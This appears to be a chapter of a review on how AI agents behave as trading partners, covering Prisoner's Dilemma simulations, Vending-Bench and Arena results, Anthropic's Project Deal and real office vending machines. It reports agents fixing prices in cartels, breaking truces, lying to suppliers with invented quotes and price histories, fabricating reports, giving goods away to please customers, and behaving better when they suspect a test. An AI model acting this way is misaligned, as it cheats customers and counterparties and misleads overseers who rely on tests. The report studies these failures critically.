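Researchers also use groups of language models as stand-ins for groups of people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment in which each participant played the Prisoner's Dilemma with several neighbours at once. They tried nine open models and continued with Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to people's.

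Llama 4's cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. In a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and Llama 4 agents 29%. But cooperation rates varied much more among people than among agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points. The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours, and often more strongly. After defecting on the grid, people were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had just cooperated, whereas Llama 4 agents were less likely to. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human ones but did not correct these reactions. Part of the overall match is due to selection, since the researchers chose the model for its fit to the same human data.

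Differences between individuals matter for trust even when a simulation gets the average right. Two groups of customers might both cooperate 40% of the time. In one, every customer cooperates at random, with a 40% chance in each deal. In the other, 40% of customers always cooperate and 60% never do. Only in the second group can a wholesaler use a customer's first deal to predict how that customer will act later. A simulation that makes customers too alike would therefore underestimate how useful a track record is.

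This problem is smaller when researchers simulate a population of AI agents, because they can use the same models that businesses use. Vaid's experiments are good evidence that an accepted cheat can change how other agents behave. The measured rates are much less likely to carry over to a real market, which mixes models, owners and instructions. If a market had equal numbers of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 agents, their cheating rates after one accepted cheat (96%, 58% and 0%) would average about 51%. The agents that refused to cheat would also give their neighbours fewer cheats to copy. But operators who keep whichever agents pass an automatic check would favour agents that cheat.

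The Hugging Face attack shows that harmful cooperation can arise without a researcher setting it up, but it came from a test full of impossible tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen among shops. Before joining the platform, the shop could run its agent with its real instructions on a batch of correct invoices, first with an empty log and then with a log in which another agent has won a false dispute. If the agent disputes more invoices the second time, the wholesaler should not extend credit based on how it behaved with the empty log.

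## Agents trading over long periods, in simulation and with real goods

Most of the experiments so far lasted less than an hour and tested one kind of decision, but the shop's agent has to keep its arrangement with the wholesaler going for months while prices, stock and competitors change. Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler in Anthropic's office shop, tests models over long periods with Vending-Bench 2, the simulated year of business mentioned in the first section.

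An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and under the agent's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. Andon Labs' page on the benchmark describes a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each has its own score.

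### The July 2026 round

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran Arena games with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew their competitors were AI models but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could complain to a simulated management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every complaint got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and management never intervened.

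In the best-known episode, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight and that it sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation. Opus did not complain to management, because it considered Sol's move competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus matched the price of $2.14, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement.

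Such an agreement is fragile because an agent can earn more by slightly undercutting the others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose they buy 90 bottles a day and split evenly among machines with the same price. At $2.15, each of the three agents sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50 a day. If one agent drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and earns $57.60, a gain of $38.10.

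If the others match its price the next day, each of the three agents earns $19.20 a day. That is only 30 cents less than under the original agreement, so the agent that cheated would take 127 days to lose what it gained. Matching a competitor's price is a natural response to being undercut, but it punishes the cheater very little. A price war down to cost would cancel the gain in two days, but it would also eliminate the other two agents' profits.

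Across six Arena games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Unlike most announcements in the matrix games discussed earlier, a truce is an agreement another agent has accepted, so breaking it is a clearer breach. But the counts don't show what share of its truces each model broke, because they leave out how many it made. It is also unclear whether they include cases like Opus's cut to $2.14. An agent that lowers its price after its partner has already cheated is playing something like tit-for-tat.

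### Two tests with different balances

Some trade reports confuse Opus 5's results in the two tests, making it appear to have won the competitive one, in which it came second. TechRepublic describes its average balance of $11,182 as the result of a competitive year, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) makes the same mistake. That figure comes from runs in which Opus 5 had no competitors. In the July Arena round, TechFeed reports, Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000, and Kimi third with about $3,200.

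Andon Labs tested three newer models in September and published the results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table combines both rounds of tests.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 |
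| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Every model in the table earned less when it had competitors. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone, but slightly worse when they competed, so a model's balance from running alone is a poor predictor of its performance against competitors.

### How conduct changed between Claude releases

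During 2026, Claude agents from different releases behaved quite differently as trading partners. The table summarises what Andon Labs found in six releases, in the order it tested them.

| Release | Conduct towards competitors | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel of all four agents | Lied about its orders and competing prices |
| Opus 4.7 | Took part in cartels | Invented competing quotes |
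| Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices, but less often | No deception found |
| Fable 5 | Started every cartel in its Arena games | Invented a competing quote |
| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Invented competing quotes |
| Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about 30 times | Invented quotes and a price history |

Opus 4.6 profited from lying to suppliers. Claude World describes how the model got a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had been buying from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

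Opus 4.8 seemed to be a clear improvement, since Andon Labs found none of this deception and less price-fixing. Twelve days after publishing that result, however, Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the next model, Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to control a competitor's prices by making him depend on it for stock. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That difference is weak evidence at best, because two models with the same underlying rate would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double.

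TechFeed notes that just before the Arena results appeared, Anthropic had described the next release, Opus 5, as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, since a model may be honest in the situations its developer tests and dishonest when it negotiates for profit, which is the situation that matters most to a wholesaler.

Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and never did, but it still deceived suppliers. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid a distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid these lower prices. It also said it had bought from the distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The competing supplier matched the false price.

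These are failures of intention in the sense used earlier, because Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Ordinary mistakes about prices, which are common, aren't counted.

OpenAI's models changed too. GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. A wholesaler who had learned to trust GPT agents' statements would have had no warning of this change.

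Comparisons between releases are imperfect because the competitors also changed. Opus 5 met GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself proposed a price floor, while Opus 5.5 met GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded. Cartels need willing partners, so some of the improvement in Opus 5.5 may be due to its competitors. The evidence about suppliers is stronger, because the suppliers are part of the simulation and many of the lies occurred in runs without competitors.

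### Honesty and profit

Opus 4.8 was honest but earned much less than Opus 4.7, which might suggest that an honest agent is bound to do badly. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 did and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a useless "membership".

But poor memory is a likely cause of these losses, because an agent that has lost the details of its last dispute with a supplier is easy to cheat, however honest it is. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as at the next setting down. This filled its context window more often, and each time the program had to compress the record of earlier events. With less reasoning, Opus 4.8 earned considerably more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

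GPT-6 Astra is the better test of whether honesty is profitable, and it earned $15,515 alone, more than any of the models that lied. The July Arena round had a similar result. Over six games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds and still finished ahead of Opus 5, which paid $8.54. These comparisons show that a shop owner can have an agent that both makes money and tells suppliers the truth. They don't show that honesty raises profits, since the models also differ in general ability.

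### Reliable partners with a common victim

Opus 4.8 kept some of its price agreements very well. After agreeing with competitors to coordinate, it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also warned a competitor that had cut prices that a price war would ruin them, and asked it to return to the old prices.

By the standards of the earlier games, this is good cooperation, including the offer to resume it after a defection. But customers, who have no part in the agreement, now pay $2.68 for a drink that cost $2.00.

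The number of broken truces is therefore a doubtful measure of trustworthiness. When Sol undercut the $2.15 floor, it betrayed two other agents, but a tourist paid a cent less. If all three had kept their word for the year, they would have had perfect records as partners while overcharging their customers. Most of what supports honest trade between two agents, such as repeated dealings, good records and credible retaliation, also supports a cartel. Enforceable contracts are an exception, because courts don't enforce agreements to fix prices.

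Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing products between competitors. NeuronFeed describes a case in which Fable 5 refused in writing to enter any price-fixing agreement, while reasoning privately that matching its competitors' higher prices would probably maximise everyone's profit. Matching those prices did not break its word, and without seeing its private reasoning, a customer could hardly have told the result from ordinary competition.

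The shop's owner could face the same problem. If the shop's agent and the agents of three neighbouring shops all raise the price of milk in the same week, the owner will see higher profits and friendly messages. The agent's record with the wholesaler would not reveal this.

### Is it only a game?

Models may treat a simulation as a game that allows conduct they would avoid in real trade. The transcripts partly support this objection. Opus 4.8 reasoned that coordinating prices by message was "allowed in this sim", and Fable 5 thought it could skip paying customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". The instructions also say that only the final balance counts.

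Andon Labs accepts that models often know they are in a simulation and that this can help them excuse what they do, but argues that it doesn't fully explain their behavior. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If nothing in the simulation mattered to the model, it would have had no reason to refuse.

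Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5's limits depended on how easily an act could be detected rather than how harmful it was. It calls this speculative and warns against reading too much into one test. Opus 4.8's reasons for behaving well fit the suggestion, since it usually mentioned possible punishment, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well to avoid punishment could be safe for a wholesaler who counts every can but become unsafe if the wholesaler stops counting.

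The reply persuasively counters the claim that the results mean nothing, but it doesn't show how often the same models would lie in real trade. The results could also understate lying, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

The clearest evidence for this comes from a small programming experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The models worked on a task with a tempting shortcut, and some runs included an added sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the finding very tentative, and it concerns one unusual task.

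Models also seem to be growing more aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares Anthropic's automated audits, in which a judge model looks for signs that a model's choice was affected by suspecting a test. The judge found such signs in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, which a business would need to know.

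The suspicion also made Fable 5.2 trust others less. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model remembered reading the paper about Vending-Bench and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it finished twelfth.

Fable 5.2 was partly right, since the benchmark does include suppliers who cheat or go out of business. But an agent that treats an honest delay as a trap would frustrate a real wholesaler, who might not be able to win a large order with any reasonable number of good deliveries.

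### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company let agents trade real goods in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers and haggled in the company's chat program without consulting the people they represented. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

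Anthropic also ran three parallel copies of the market, in which agents reached deals that nobody carried out. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two copies, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The participants did not know about this difference. The same people offered the same goods in every market, so Anthropic could compare results when only the agent changed.

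Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents. When an item was sold by an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, the Opus agent got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. With the other side's model held constant, Opus earned $2.68 more per item than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. The average employee took part in about five deals in the real market, so at these rates someone represented by Haiku would have lost about $14 on a budget of $100, not counting the deals Haiku failed to make.

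The participants' instructions mattered less. Those who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their goods for about $6 more, but they had also asked for higher prices. After Anthropic controlled for this, the instruction had no detectable effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Owners may therefore gain little by telling their agents to bargain harder.

### A disadvantage that people did not notice

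After the trading, participants rated their deals without knowing which model had made them. They rated Opus's and Haiku's deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is reasonable but not strong. With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is consistent with either no preference or a moderate preference for Opus. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, a model that got better terms in both roles could still average 4, because the ratings for its purchases and sales would cancel out.

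Still, the disadvantage could go unnoticed. Thirty-eight dollars for a broken bicycle looks fair until someone sees the bicycle sell for $65. The shop's owner is in the same position when the agent reports that it has settled next month's prices with the wholesaler. The agent may have been honest with everyone and paid every bill, and the shop may still pay too much. To find out, the owner would need a comparison, such as having a second model negotiate some of the orders.

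Project Deal provides less evidence about whether the agents kept their word to each other, because the goods were delivered by people, who were colleagues and would see each other again. The agents sometimes wrote things that were untrue. One explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home, which Anthropic attributes to the model playing the part of a person online. A wholesaler who got such an excuse for a late payment would learn nothing about the real reason.

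### Real vending machines in 2025

By August 2025, Andon Labs had placed seven real vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers more than 500 customers, six models and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help.

The agents' main weakness was trying too hard to please. One, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" at which it sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer talked it into selling him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and it then let him pay with the new credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. After someone asked whether it could afford all this, the agent asked Andon Labs for help and ended up cancelling the happy-hour orders.

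The agent's generosity gave customers good reason to be glad they were dealing with it, but it also made the agent's promises less reliable, because an agent that promises a truck for $1 can't deliver one. Anthropic found a similar tendency to please customers in its own office shop that year.

The agents also deceived people, but mostly to give them what they had asked for. One running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled Amazon shopping carts, described its inputs in detail, and kept up the story when an employee accused it of lying. A small open model made up names for a four-person pricing team and, separately, fabricated a safety inspection report. Such fabrications can be worse for a business partner than a false price quote, because buyers expect some bluffing about prices but usually trust an inspection report.

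Human approval kept some of these failures from doing damage. Customers set up chat profiles with the same name and picture as an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to approve every purchase. Because of this safeguard, the trials can't show how much money an unsupervised agent would have lost.

### What simulation and real trade can each establish

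The models running real vending machines in 2025 gave too much away, while many of those running simulated ones in 2026 refused refunds and cheated suppliers. The difference may come from dealing with real people rather than a simulation, or from the 2026 models being newer. Testing the same model snapshot in both settings with the same instructions would separate these explanations, but Anthropic and Andon Labs have not published such a test.

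Simulation is better than trials with real goods for showing that a model lied and for comparing models. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs knows every true price, can read the agent's reasoning, and can rerun the same simulated year with another model. But simulation can't show how often an agent would lie to a person, and the samples are small, with five or six solo runs per model and four to six games per Arena round.

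Real trade involves people who behave in ways no designer planned, such as the impostors who wanted cheap laptops. But many of the customers in these offices worked for AI companies and tried to trick the agents for fun, often several times a day, which Andon Labs acknowledges made the setting less realistic. Project Deal combined real goods with random assignment of models, which makes its price comparisons the most convincing field result here, although they come from markets where no goods changed hands. The project lasted a week and was designed to be friendly.

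None of these studies is independent of the companies involved. Andon Labs designed Vending-Bench, ran it, and chose which transcripts to quote. Anthropic studied its own models with its own employees as participants, and it worked with Andon Labs on the office shop. The findings are still worth considering, and several are unflattering to Anthropic's models, but outside researchers have not yet repeated them.

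The studies also do not cover the case that matters most to the wholesaler, where the same two parties trade real goods for many months and one of them changes its model partway through. Businesses that already buy and sell through agents must be collecting evidence of this kind in their accounts. That evidence would be far more useful if they recorded which model snapshot placed each order and what instructions it had.
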